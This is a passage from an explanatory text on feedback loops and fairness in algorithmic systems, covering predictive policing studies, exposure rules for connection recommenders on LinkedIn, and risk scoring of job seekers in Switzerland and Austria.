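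The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. In the basic urn model, the police never discard old incidents, which slows the drift. If each district started with 100 incidents, b's share would reach only about 61% after 26,000 incidents. Software that relies on recent data drifts faster, as in the table, but if each round lasted a year, b's share would still take a decade to reach 72%.

Reports from the public slow the drift further because they enter the records wherever the officer happens to be. If these reports reflect true crime rates, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the following long-run results for the same two districts:

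| Weight on incidents found by patrols | b's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 0% | 52% |

The error is larger when crime rates differ more. With rates of 10% and 20% and equal weights, b gets 73% of patrols instead of 67%. Ensign and colleagues stress that public reports can't remove the feedback entirely, but judging by the table, the type of offence seems to matter a lot. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene make about 6%. Burglary records are therefore probably close to the bottom row, and records of drug possession, which has no victim to report it, are probably close to the top.

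### Discounting incidents that patrols find

To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that police find, and discarding a larger share from places they patrol more often. With two districts, the police keep an incident with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In round 10, they would keep 70% of the 30 incidents from a and 30% of the 77 from b. That leaves 21 and 23, putting b's share back at 52%. They could also keep every incident and weight it in inverse proportion to the number of patrols, a standard method in survey statistics. Incidents that the public reports don't need this correction.

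A police force can apply this correction without changing the forecasting software, as long as it knows where its patrols went. But the correction can't recover information about a district nobody visits. It also assumes officers are equally likely to notice a given offence in either district. If they search twice as many people per patrol in b, the corrected records will still overstate b's crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovered and reported incidents don't reflect true crime rates.

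### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records with an independent estimate of where drug users lived in Oakland, California. They made the estimate by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

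The researchers then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor of predictive policing software, on the city's drug-crime records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across these groups.

This disparity came from the existing records, since the algorithm's choices had not yet affected the data. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed in targeted places by 20% and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted a growing difference between targeted and other places. This loop is milder than the urn because the increase is fixed, so however often police return, recorded crime in a targeted place can't exceed 1.2 times its original level.

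Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their correction. One district had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1, but the estimated ratio of drug use was 1.6 to 1, so the first district should have received 61% of patrols. When the urn simulation used only incidents found by patrols, that district ended up with all the patrols. With the correction, its share moved towards 61%. They also ran PredPol's algorithm 300 times for a simulated year. Its forecasts varied widely between runs, but with the correction they fluctuated around the right ratio.

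Critics can object that people don't always use or sell drugs where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, replies that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It also points out that the feedback result doesn't depend on where drug users live.

A more serious limitation is that the study didn't examine predictions any police force had used, as The Markup (2021) notes. PredPol has said it doesn't use drug offences or arrests to make predictions. The Oakland results therefore show what could happen if a police force used drug records, not what PredPol's customers were doing.

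### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses the best-known field test, a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, an algorithm and a human analyst produced separate maps of 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. The researchers picked one of the two maps at random to give to officers and didn't tell them which kind it was.

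The ethnic mix of arrests was nearly the same under both. These are the shares of arrests across the three divisions, counting only the three groups in the analysis:

| Group | Days with analyst maps | Days with algorithm maps |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.70), and the total number of arrests changed little. Inside the target areas, however, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 169 to 326, after adjusting for the number of days. Arrests of black people there rose from 82 to 182. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the overall increase to the algorithm's choice of areas with more crime. Arrests per reported crime fell in one division and did not change significantly in the other two. The ethnic mix of those arrested inside the target areas didn't differ significantly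 either, but with so few arrests the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

The trial is good evidence that switching from an analyst's map to the algorithm's did not immediately change the ethnic mix of arrests, but it provides little evidence about a slow feedback loop, mainly because the two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions and used the same crime records. If policing on algorithm days had inflated the records for one neighbourhood, the analysts would have worked from those inflated records the next day. Both maps would then have shifted together, and comparing them would not have revealed the loop. Each division's trial also lasted less than eight months.

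The algorithm used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which made a loop less likely because extra drug arrests in a target area could not affect later maps. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for a system that uses arrests or offences that police have discretion over. They also note that the trial can't show whether the arrests under either map were biased. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol and are directors of the company, according to the disclosure in the published paper.

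To detect a slow feedback loop, a trial would need to assign each whole district to one method for several years, keep the districts' records separate, and compare those records with an independent measure of crime.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) compared places that received extra patrols with similar places that did not. In November 2019, a large US police force added burglaries to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime maps. PredPol kept calculating target areas from the old list of crimes but no longer sent them to officers, so those areas served as a comparison group. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. Some evidence suggested that they also increased recorded traffic offences.

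These effects push the records in opposite directions. If patrols deter burglary, recorded burglaries fall and the software sends fewer officers, creating a balancing loop. If patrols find more traffic offences and the software uses those records as input, it sends more officers. Jabri also found that the patrols widened the gap between black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime and traffic incidents. The Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, while Jabri measured the effect of patrolling a place at all, so the two results are compatible.

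### When victims don't report crimes

Using only crimes reported by victims avoids the loop in the urn model, but the records can still be wrong. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) examined this in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, using a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá. The share of victims who had reported the crime to police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

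In the district of Usaquén, 18% of people were victims of crime in the first half of the year, and 13% of those victims reported it. In Kennedy, 13% were victims and 28% of them reported it. The police would therefore receive about 2.3 reports per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy, although Usaquén had more victims per resident.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime based on these figures and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes. Each day it selected 50 one-kilometre squares as hot spots. Usaquén got 20% of the hot spots it should have, while Kennedy got 126%. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. A simple moving average produced similar disparities, so the problem was not specific to PredPol's type of model.

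The simulation had no feedback from patrols to crime or reporting, so these errors came entirely from unequal reporting. In practice, policing may also affect who reports. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research that people are more willing to report crimes if they see the police as just and legitimate. Unfair policing could therefore reduce reports and make a district look safer. Conversely, a reform that raised the reporting rate from 30% to 36% would increase recorded crime by 20% even if actual crime stayed the same. For this reason, *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of crime policy in Bolivia, tracks actual and reported crime separately.

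Poor or minority neighbourhoods do not always report less crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were black, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairs. The direction of the error has to be measured for each city and type of crime.

### Three hundred days in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crimes have been most concentrated. The study used real crime records from Baltimore and simulated 300 days in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether the public reported any crimes.

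On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five, it had the smallest gap between the average police presence in black and white neighbourhoods. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, and in only three under a hot-spot method that used a long crime history. By the last day, the hot-spot method was also more accurate than PredPol in six settings. A different system could therefore perform best in a short test than in a long one.

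The direction of the racial gap depended on the data. PredPol shifted patrols towards black neighbourhoods over time when it used records of aggravated assault, and towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes. Sometimes the gap narrowed because patrols were moving away from the group that had more of them at the start. If that movement continues, the gap closes and then reopens in the other direction, and an audit done at the moment it closes would find parity.

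The simulation treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and assumes the same reporting rate everywhere, so it leaves out the Bogotá problem. It also ignores deterrence. Its detection rule is more realistic than the urn's in one respect, because each additional officer detects fewer new crimes. One officer in a neighbourhood detects half of the crimes, two detect 75% and four detect 94%. These diminishing returns weaken the feedback loop in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods. They would also make the correction by Ensign and colleagues overshoot, since dividing incidents by the number of patrols would make a heavily patrolled district look safer than it is.

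Feedback can even create hot spots where none existed. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes an earlier British simulation in which hot spots formed from randomly generated crime data. Semsar and colleagues question whether the algorithm caused them, because the simulation sent police only to the ten highest-ranked areas, which would concentrate patrols under any ranking.

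### What an auditor can compute

Police records contain enough information for some fairness statistics but not others:

| Statistic, compared between groups or districts | Can police data alone provide it? |
|---|---|
| Patrols per resident | Yes, with patrol logs and a census |
| Patrols per recorded crime | Yes, but it is equal by design if patrols follow the records |
| Arrests by ethnic group | Yes, but not compared with actual offending |
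| Incidents found per patrol | Yes, but it depends on how hard officers search |
| Patrols per actual crime | No |
| Share of actual crimes that police detect | No |

Demographic parity, here meaning equal patrols per resident, is again the easiest criterion to check. Equal opportunity would require police to be present at the same share of actual crimes in each district. If this share were calculated only from incidents that patrols found, it would be 100% everywhere, the same problem that arises when a lender has data only on accepted applicants.

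The same problem affects tests of accuracy. Before round 10 of the urn example, a forecast based on the records puts 70% of incidents in b, and 72% of the incidents that patrols then find are there. The forecast looks accurate, although b has only 52% of the crime. Lum and Isaac describe such software as "predicting future policing, not future crime".

The most useful internal check in the urn example is the rate of incidents found per patrol, which stays at 10% in district a and 11% in district b even as b's share of recorded incidents climbs to 99%. A force could make this check more reliable by sending some patrols to randomly chosen places and times and analysing their findings separately. Ensign and colleagues note that fully random patrols would reveal the true rates in their model. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% takes roughly 100 random patrols per district, but distinguishing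 10% from 11% takes about 7,500. Officers would still have to search in the same way everywhere, and patrols provide little information about burglaries or crimes inside homes.

Victim surveys are better for those crimes because they include offences that nobody reported, but they need to be large. If the Bogotá survey had covered its districts equally, each would have had about 530 respondents. With 13% of them victims, each district's reporting rate would be based on about 70 people and have a margin of error of around 11 percentage points. Some of the measured differences between districts could therefore be due to chance. The US National Crime Victimization Survey covers about 95,000 households, but it has no published reporting rates for individual neighbourhoods.

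Even an accurate district survey only partly fixes the forecasts. When Akpinar and colleagues divided the predicted crime in each district by its reporting rate, most districts got about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. Choosing the right squares would require a reporting rate for each one, which would mean surveying hundreds of small areas separately.

Police records could help decide where to survey first. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, divided Mexico City into 1,058 areas and used 1.8 million crime records to find areas whose reporting patterns differed from those of otherwise similar areas. They caution that an unusual pattern could reflect under-reporting, a real difference in crime or something else, such as land use, and that the records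 alone can't show which. For drug possession, a victim survey would not determine the cause either, so a force would need random patrols or an anonymous health survey like the one behind the Oakland estimates.

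## Equal exposure on a growing social network

Sites such as LinkedIn and Twitter suggest people for their members to connect with or follow. Each accepted suggestion changes the network itself, whereas patrols in the policing urn changed only the crime records. A site can show two groups equally often while one group's networks grow faster, because new connections also depend on who views the suggestions and who accepts them.

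### How one suggestion leads to the next

LinkedIn's version, People You May Know, draws on shared connections, employers, education and imported contacts, according to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*. A simple recommender of this kind works in a cycle:

1. For each viewer, it collects people the viewer isn't connected to, often friends of friends.
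2. It estimates the chance that the viewer and each candidate will connect. More common connections mean a higher estimate.
3. It shows the candidates with the highest estimates.
4. If two people connect, each becomes a friend of a friend to the other's contacts, which changes the next round of candidates and estimates.

Someone with 50 connections can therefore appear on many more lists than someone with 10. This is a rich-get-richer loop, in which people with many connections find it easier to gain more.

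The training data can strengthen the loop. In *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020) explain that LinkedIn's model learned from past suggestions and whether members had sent an invitation. Less active members appeared less often in those data, so the model could become more and more biased towards active ones.

An early lead does not necessarily reflect merit. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026) simulated users who reacted to content at random. When the site ranked content by overall popularity, early engagement predicted later exposure almost perfectly. When the site used collaborative filtering, which relies on the tastes of similar users, early engagement did not predict later exposure at all.

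### Equal exposure, unequal growth

Suppose groups a and b have 100 members each. Members of group a average 60 connections and members of group b average 40. In each round, members look at one suggestion for every ten connections they have, so group a looks at 600 and group b at 400. Half of the suggestions on every list show group a and half show group b. The chance that two people connect is proportional to the product of their numbers of connections, as the expected number of common connections would be in a randomly linked network:

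| Viewer | Person shown | Suggestions | Chance of connecting | New connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 300 | 9% | 27 |
| a | b | 300 | 6% | 18 |
| b | a | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| b | b | 200 | 4% | 8 |

The site shows each group 500 times, which satisfies demographic parity of exposure. A connection counts for both people, so group a's members gain 84 connections in total (27 × 2 + 18 + 12) and group b's gain 46. If the same rules apply for 20 rounds, group a's average rises to 88 and group b's to 55. The gap between the averages grows from 20 connections to 33, although exposure is equal in every round.

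Other rules would give these results in the first round:

| Rule | Times shown, a | Times shown, b | Connections gained, a | Connections gained, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the likeliest connections | 1,000 | 0 | 132 | 24 |
| Equal exposure | 500 | 500 | 84 | 46 |
| Equal gains from being shown | 400 | 600 | 74 | 50 |
| Equal gains overall | 229 | 771 | 58 | 58 |

The third rule shows group b more often to make up for its lower chance of connecting. Each group then gains about 31 connections by appearing on other people's lists, but group a gains another 43 by looking at suggestions, while group b gains only 19. To equalise total gains, the site has to show group b 77% of the time. This stops the gap from growing but still leaves group a 20 connections ahead.

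### The simulation by Akpinar and colleagues

In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) tested the second and third rules in a more detailed model. They simulated 1,000 members, 65% from a majority group and 35% from a minority, over 2,500 steps. Majority members started with an average of about 34 connections, compared with 26 for minority members.

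Each list contained 20 people. The chance that a viewer connected with someone on it depended on the size of the viewer's network, their common connections and their similarity. Members with larger networks also received suggestions more often. The recommender chose lists to maximise the expected benefit to the viewer, in some runs subject to one of two criteria. Let v be the attention that a person's place on the list attracts, with third place worth half as much as first, and let p be the estimated chance that the viewer and that person connect. For every list:

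- Demographic parity of exposure requires the average of v to be the same in both groups.
- Dynamic parity of utility requires the average of p × v to be the same. The values of p change as the network grows, which makes the criterion dynamic. It comes from Basu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fairness in Two-Sided Marketplaces*.

With no criterion, the majority got 75.5% of the exposure, and its lead in average network size grew from 30% to 60%. With the exposure criterion, it got 66.3%, close to its 65% share of the population. An aggregate check would have shown almost perfect parity, but the gap in average network size was still growing, only more slowly. By the end, minority members averaged only 2.1 more connections than they would have had without the criterion.

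Under the utility criterion, the gap grew more slowly than with equal exposure, and minority members ended with 2.6 more connections than without a criterion. The majority made up 65.4% of the people who gained a connection by being shown, so a check of that figure would also have shown parity. But when Akpinar and colleagues counted both people in each new connection, the majority's share averaged 68.7%, which means majority members gained about 18% more new connections per person than minority members.

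That 18% is smaller than the majority's initial lead of 30%, so the average alone would imply that the percentage lead shrank while the absolute gap grew. But the researchers report that the majority's share of all connections rose. The average and the rise in share can both be correct if the later steps, when more connections formed, favoured the majority more strongly. An auditor should therefore track both the absolute gap and the ratio.

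Both criteria equalise something only for the people on a list, but majority members also had an advantage as viewers, because they looked at more lists and connected with more of the people on them. Akpinar and colleagues built this advantage into the model and say that it needs checking in practice, since people with very large networks may stop looking at suggestions. Nobody leaves the site in this model, unlike in the models where errors drive users away. Although most of the researchers had worked at LinkedIn, they used no data from its members, so the simulation shows how a gap can grow but not how fast it grows on a real site.

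### Why equal exposure closes only part of the gap

A simpler model, related to the policing urn, explains the result. In each round, a newcomer joins and connects to one existing member. The site suggests members in proportion to their number of connections until the newcomer accepts one. Suppose 35% of newcomers belong to the minority, and everyone accepts 70% of suggestions from their own group and 30% from the other. The minority's long-run share of connections is then about 32%.

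Equal exposure means that 35% of the site's suggestions are minority members, whatever the size of their networks. Out of 100 suggestions to a minority newcomer, 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 would lead to a connection with a minority member and 65 × 0.3 = 19.5 to a connection with a majority member. About 56% of minority newcomers therefore connect to a minority member, and the same calculation gives 19% for majority newcomers. In the long run, the minority has 33.3% of connections, whatever the network looked like at the start.

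Equal exposure removes the feedback loop in which larger networks lead to more suggestions, and this closes about two fifths of the shortfall from 35%. People's preference for their own group still favours the larger group. In the full simulation, larger networks also make a suggestion more likely to succeed, which may be why the gap kept growing there.

Akpinar and colleagues proved that a rule can close the rest of the gap if it adjusts to the current state of the network so that every newcomer has a 35% chance of connecting to a minority member. With the figures above, the rule would show minority members to majority newcomers 56% of the time and to minority newcomers 19% of the time. Both groups would mostly see people they are inclined to reject. Allowing connections only within each group would also equalise average network sizes, but the researchers consider that undesirable.

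### Correcting deviations from a target

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* describes a more flexible approach, in which the site sets a target, measures how far behind each group is and corrects in proportion. Suppose the site wants to show group b 1,000 times over 100 days:

1. After 40 days, the group should have had 400 showings. If it has had 360, it is 40 behind.
2. The site multiplies the shortfall by a number called the gain, say 0.002, and adds the result, 0.08, to the score of everyone in group b. Someone with a 12% chance of connecting now ranks as if the chance were 20%.
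3. When the group catches up, the boost falls to zero.

Exposure doesn't have to be equal on any particular day, so the site can show a group more on days when more viewers are interested in it. This usually lowers relevance less than requiring equal exposure on every list. The paper also shows that the rule is a form of gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, with the gain as its step size.

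If the target is equal exposure, however, the rule still has the same weakness. The paper therefore uses a fast controller to adjust individual lists to meet an exposure target, and a slower process to choose targets according to how exposure changes the population. On a social network, the slower process could track the minority's share of connections and raise the minority's exposure whenever that share was below target.

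The paper gives no stability theorem, but a one-line model shows the main conditions. Let e be the deviation from the target, and suppose it grows by 10% per round without correction. If the correction removes g times the deviation, then

e′ = (1.1 − g) × e

The gap shrinks only if g is between 0.1 and 2.1. At g = 0.05, the correction is too weak and the gap still grows by 5% per round. At g = 0.6, the gap halves each round. At g = 2.3, the site overcorrects, so the lead switches between the groups each round and keeps growing. If the site acts on measurements that are one round old, the upper limit falls from 2.1 to 1, so a site with delayed data needs gentler corrections.

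A stable correction can still leave a gap between the groups. If one group's greater activity adds one connection to the gap every round, the rule with g = 0.6 settles at a gap of two connections. To remove that remaining gap, the site would also have to respond to the total of past gaps. The correction is also limited by the number of places on a list, and it works only if exposure produces connections.

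The choice of target matters as much as the gain. In another of the paper's examples, content creators tend to leave if they get less than about 10% of views. One creator appeals to most users, another to a small group, and a third to almost nobody. Maximising immediate value gives the niche creator less than 5% of views. If that creator leaves, the value of the small group's best option falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum exposure keeps the niche creator, but also shows users content they don't want. Setting the minimum in proportion to relevance avoids this, although, according to the paper, a site may still want to protect an unpopular creator who is the only source of some viewpoint.

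A site rarely knows how its population will respond. The paper lists the lack of validated models and long-run data among the main obstacles. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Their approach allows short-term losses in order to reach a fairer population.

### Evidence from real platforms

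Nandy and colleagues tested fairness rules on LinkedIn's connection suggestions in a live randomised experiment. They wanted qualified members to be equally visible whether they used the site often or rarely. An equal-opportunity rule increased invitations sent to infrequent members by 5.7% and accepted invitations by 4.9%, with no significant change for frequent members. An equalised-odds rule produced about half those gains.

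This is good evidence that a site can redirect suggestions without harming active members, at least at first. But the groups were defined by activity, not race or gender, and the published results don't include network sizes over time. The gap could also keep growing despite a 4.9% increase. If frequent members gained ten connections a month and infrequent members two, the increase would mean the gap grew by about 7.9 connections a month instead of 8.

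LinkedIn also lowered the ranking of people who already had many unanswered invitations. VentureBeat reports that members sent 1% fewer invitations, but the people who received them visited the site 1% more often. The company said it looked forward to measuring fairness by age, race and gender.

*LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site* (Kahn, 2020) reports that the company had begun testing every change to its site with the Atkinson index, a measure of income inequality that it applied to outcomes such as engagement. Notifying less-engaged users about new features greatly improved equality, as did making the site faster and more reliable, especially for people with slow connections. Such changes could help viewers whom an exposure criterion doesn't reach because they rarely look at suggestions. The index can also reveal effects that don't show up in averages, but it measures inequality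 between individuals, and LinkedIn lacked data on most members' ethnicity.

*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) used test accounts to audit Twitter's suggestions and found mixed evidence on whether they favour popular accounts. Test accounts that followed the suggestions ended up with contacts who were more popular than those of test accounts that relied on social endorsement, but about as popular as those of a comparison group of Twitter users. The audit doesn't show whether gaps between demographic groups widen over time.

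Evidence on long-run gaps between demographic groups is scarce, and none of these platform studies tested whether equal exposure narrows or widens them. Large experiments are possible, though. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022) used randomised changes to People You May Know to study whether weak ties help people change jobs. The changes affected more than 20 million people, who formed two billion new connections over five years. With reliable group data, similar experiments could compare how networks grow under different fairness rules.

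Experiments comparing suggestion rules would need careful design, because people who receive one version of the suggestions connect with people who receive another, so a change for one half of the site also affects the other half. A platform could reduce this problem by finding communities with few links between them and assigning everyone in a community to the same rule. It would then have to follow each group's total connections for years, including those its members gain as viewers of suggestions.

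## Estimating the effect of job-seeker scoring before it is used

Many public employment services use statistical models to predict which job seekers will have trouble finding work, and these predictions help decide who gets training, coaching or other support. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, estimated how such scoring would change the gap between women's and men's long-term unemployment in Switzerland. They estimated the effects of support from real outcomes, using records from before any office adopted the scoring policies, whereas the lending simulations relied on invented rules for how people respond to decisions.

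### One score, opposite policies

Roughly a third of OECD countries use models to score job seekers (Rambjer, *Prediction versus Discretion*, 2025). These models usually predict the risk of long-term unemployment, commonly defined as more than a year without work. Other countries, including Germany, still rely on caseworkers' judgement (*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, 2026).

Two services can use similar scores in opposite ways. The service in Flanders, Belgium, has used them to decide whom to contact first, starting with the people at highest risk. Austria's service developed a system that sorts job seekers into three groups:

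- The high-chance group has at least a 66% predicted chance of working for three of the next seven months.
- The low-chance group has less than a 25% predicted chance of working for six of the next 24 months.
- Everyone else is in the medium-chance group.

The Austrian service planned to concentrate expensive programmes on the medium-chance group because it expected people with good prospects to find work anyway and people with poor prospects to benefit too little. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the labour ministry approved the system, but concerns from the data protection authority had so far kept it out of use.

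Zezulka and Genin point out that the Austrian model lowered the predicted chances of women with care obligations but not those of men. Whether a biased score harms women depends on how the office uses it. A woman with a lower prediction could lose support under the Austrian plan, while in Flanders she would move up the list.

### Equal errors, different gaps

Suppose 100 women and 100 men register as unemployed, and the office's scores are accurate:

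| Risk of long-term unemployment | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45 | 15 |
| 40% | 15 | 45 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 |

Without support, 41 women and 35 men would become long-term unemployed, a gap of 6 percentage points. If the office predicts long-term unemployment for everyone in the top band and nobody else, its predictions are wrong for 32% of the women and 32% of the men, so they satisfy equalised loss.

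The office has 40 training places, and training lowers anyone's risk by 20 percentage points. It can assign the places in several ways:

| Who gets the places | Women trained | Men trained | Women long-term unemployed | Men long-term unemployed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk | 30 | 10 | 35 | 33 | 2 |
| People at 40% risk | 10 | 30 | 39 | 29 | 10 |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 20 | 20 | 37 | 31 | 6 |

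All three policies use the same scores and reduce the total from 76 to 68, but one narrows the gap, one widens it and one leaves it unchanged. The result also depends on whom the training helps. If it worked only for people at 40% risk, giving it to those at 60% would help no one and leave the gap at 6 points.

A later audit of prediction errors could also mislead. Once the office trains people in the top band, fewer of them become long-term unemployed, so more of the original predictions turn out wrong. The error rate rises to 38% for women and 34% for men, although the gap in unemployment has shrunk from 6 points to 2. Zezulka and Genin cite a proof that two common fairness criteria based on outcomes will fail after a model's use changes decisions, if they held when the model was trained.

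### From old records to a forecast

Zezulka and Genin use a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. Its variables are gender (A), other characteristics such as education and work history (X), the risk score (R), the support decision (D) and long-term unemployment (Y). Gender and the other characteristics affect the score, the decision and the outcome, and the decision affects the outcome.

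Before the system is in use, caseworkers decide without the score, so the graph has no arrow from the score to the decision. Adopting the system adds that arrow. Most fairness criteria constrain the score, but unemployment comes after the decision in the graph.

Each person has several potential outcomes, one for every programme they might enter and one for no programme. Records show only the outcome of the option they actually got. To forecast the rate of long-term unemployment in group a, Zezulka and Genin combine the records of similar people who got different options:

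P_after(Y = 1 | a) = Σ P_before(Y = 1 | a, x, d) × P_before(x | a) × P_after(d | a, x)

The sum runs over every combination of characteristics x and decisions d. The first term is the past rate of long-term unemployment among people with those characteristics who got that support, and the second is how common the characteristics are in the group. Both come from existing records. The third is how often these people would get the support under the new policy, which the analyst works out from the policy's rules.

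In the example, 30 of the 45 women at 60% risk get training under the first policy. The forecast for women is

0.45 × (2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.6) + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.35

which matches the 35 women in the table. The proof that this formula works needs five assumptions:

- **Consistency:** a person's recorded outcome is their potential outcome under the support they got.
- **Unconfoundedness:** the records include every factor that affects both the decision and the outcome.
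- **No unprecedented decisions:** the new policy gives nobody a kind of support that similar people never got before.
- **Stable effects:** each programme works as well for a given kind of person as it did before.
- **No feedback:** the mix of people who become unemployed stays the same.

### The Swiss results

The data covered people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in 2003. Zezulka and Genin limited the sample to German-speaking cantons and made some other exclusions, which left 64,296 people. They ran the policies on half of them. They counted someone as long-term unemployed after 12 continuous months without work from the start of a programme, and estimated an equivalent starting date for people who entered no programme.

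The study had four stages:

1. The researchers estimated how each of six programmes would affect each person. They used a doubly robust method, which models both who enters a programme and what happens to them, and can tolerate an error in one of the two models.
2. They calculated risk scores with no fairness constraint, with demographic parity and with equal opportunity.
3. They ranked people by each score. The Flemish-style list started with the highest risk. The Austrian-style list put people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk first and everyone else at the end in random order.
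4. They filled the programmes in order of priority, giving each person either the most effective programme with a free place or a random one.

On average, computer courses and vocational training each lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points, and language courses lowered it by 5. Job search programmes, by far the most common kind, raised it by about 3.

The unconstrained score predicted long-term unemployment for women more often than for men. Among people who did become long-term unemployed, it identified women more often by 17 percentage points. The equal-opportunity constraint reduced that difference to about 4 points, so a one-time audit would prefer the constrained score. These are the forecasts with the Flemish-style list and the most effective available programme for each person:

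| Programme places | Constraint on the score | Women long-term unemployed | Men long-term unemployed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual assignments | None | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Same number | None | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Same number | Demographic parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 |
| Same number | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many | None | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
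| Five times as many | Demographic parity | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

(The gaps come from unrounded rates.) The constraints make women's scores more like men's, which understates women's risk and moves women down the list. Women and men then get similar numbers of places in the effective programmes, so both groups improve by similar amounts, as in the third row of the small example.

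With the existing number of places, equal opportunity leaves about 70 more women and about 70 fewer men long-term unemployed than the unconstrained score does, though women still do better than under the actual assignments. The overall long-term unemployment rate is 38.6% with or without a constraint. With five times as many places, it is 34.6% without a constraint and 34.5% with either one. These figures don't support Zezulka and Genin's claim that the constraints undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall.

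The choice of programme mattered more for the overall rate. Assigning people to random programmes instead of the most effective ones raised it from 38.6% to 40.0%. A risk score predicts who will stay unemployed, but it doesn't predict which programme would help them.

The study also tracked the gap by citizenship, which was initially four times as large as the gap by gender. Long-term unemployment was 51.5% among non-citizens and 35.7% among Swiss citizens. The unconstrained Flemish-style policy reduced this gap from 15.8 percentage points to 9.5, so an evaluation of gender alone would miss the policy's largest effect on inequality.

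### The Austrian plan and the case for equal access

With the unconstrained score and the best available programmes, the Austrian-style and Flemish-style lists both produced an overall unemployment rate of 38.6%. The gender gap was 3.4 points with the Austrian-style list and 3.2 points with the Flemish-style one.

Eppel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Austrian data. They reconstructed how the planned system would have grouped people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, then compared participants in four kinds of programme with similar non-participants. Wage subsidies and publicly funded jobs helped the low-chance group more than the medium-chance group. Training was not consistently less effective for the low-chance group, although reallocating places in external courses might bring some gain. The planned shift would therefore take support away from many of the people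 who benefit from it most. Eppel and colleagues did not forecast the gender gap, but their findings agree with the Swiss result and make the Austrian service's efficiency argument hard to defend.

Even so, some people may value equal access more than a smaller gap in unemployment. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, distinguish action fairness, which concerns who gets each programme, from value fairness, which concerns the outcomes that follow. They note that the law often requires action fairness, citing the Swiss constitution's ban on discrimination. Also using Swiss administrative data, they found that making programme assignments independent of sensitive characteristics reduced average employment only slightly. Some job seekers gained and others lost, mainly among people who already had a weak position in the labour market. An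 office that chooses equal access can use such estimates to find out who is worse off as a result.

### Hidden differences between participants

Unconfoundedness is the assumption most likely to fail, because caseworkers meet people in person and notice things that aren't in the records. In *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found that counsellors seemed to have valuable information about job seekers' prospects beyond the risk score.

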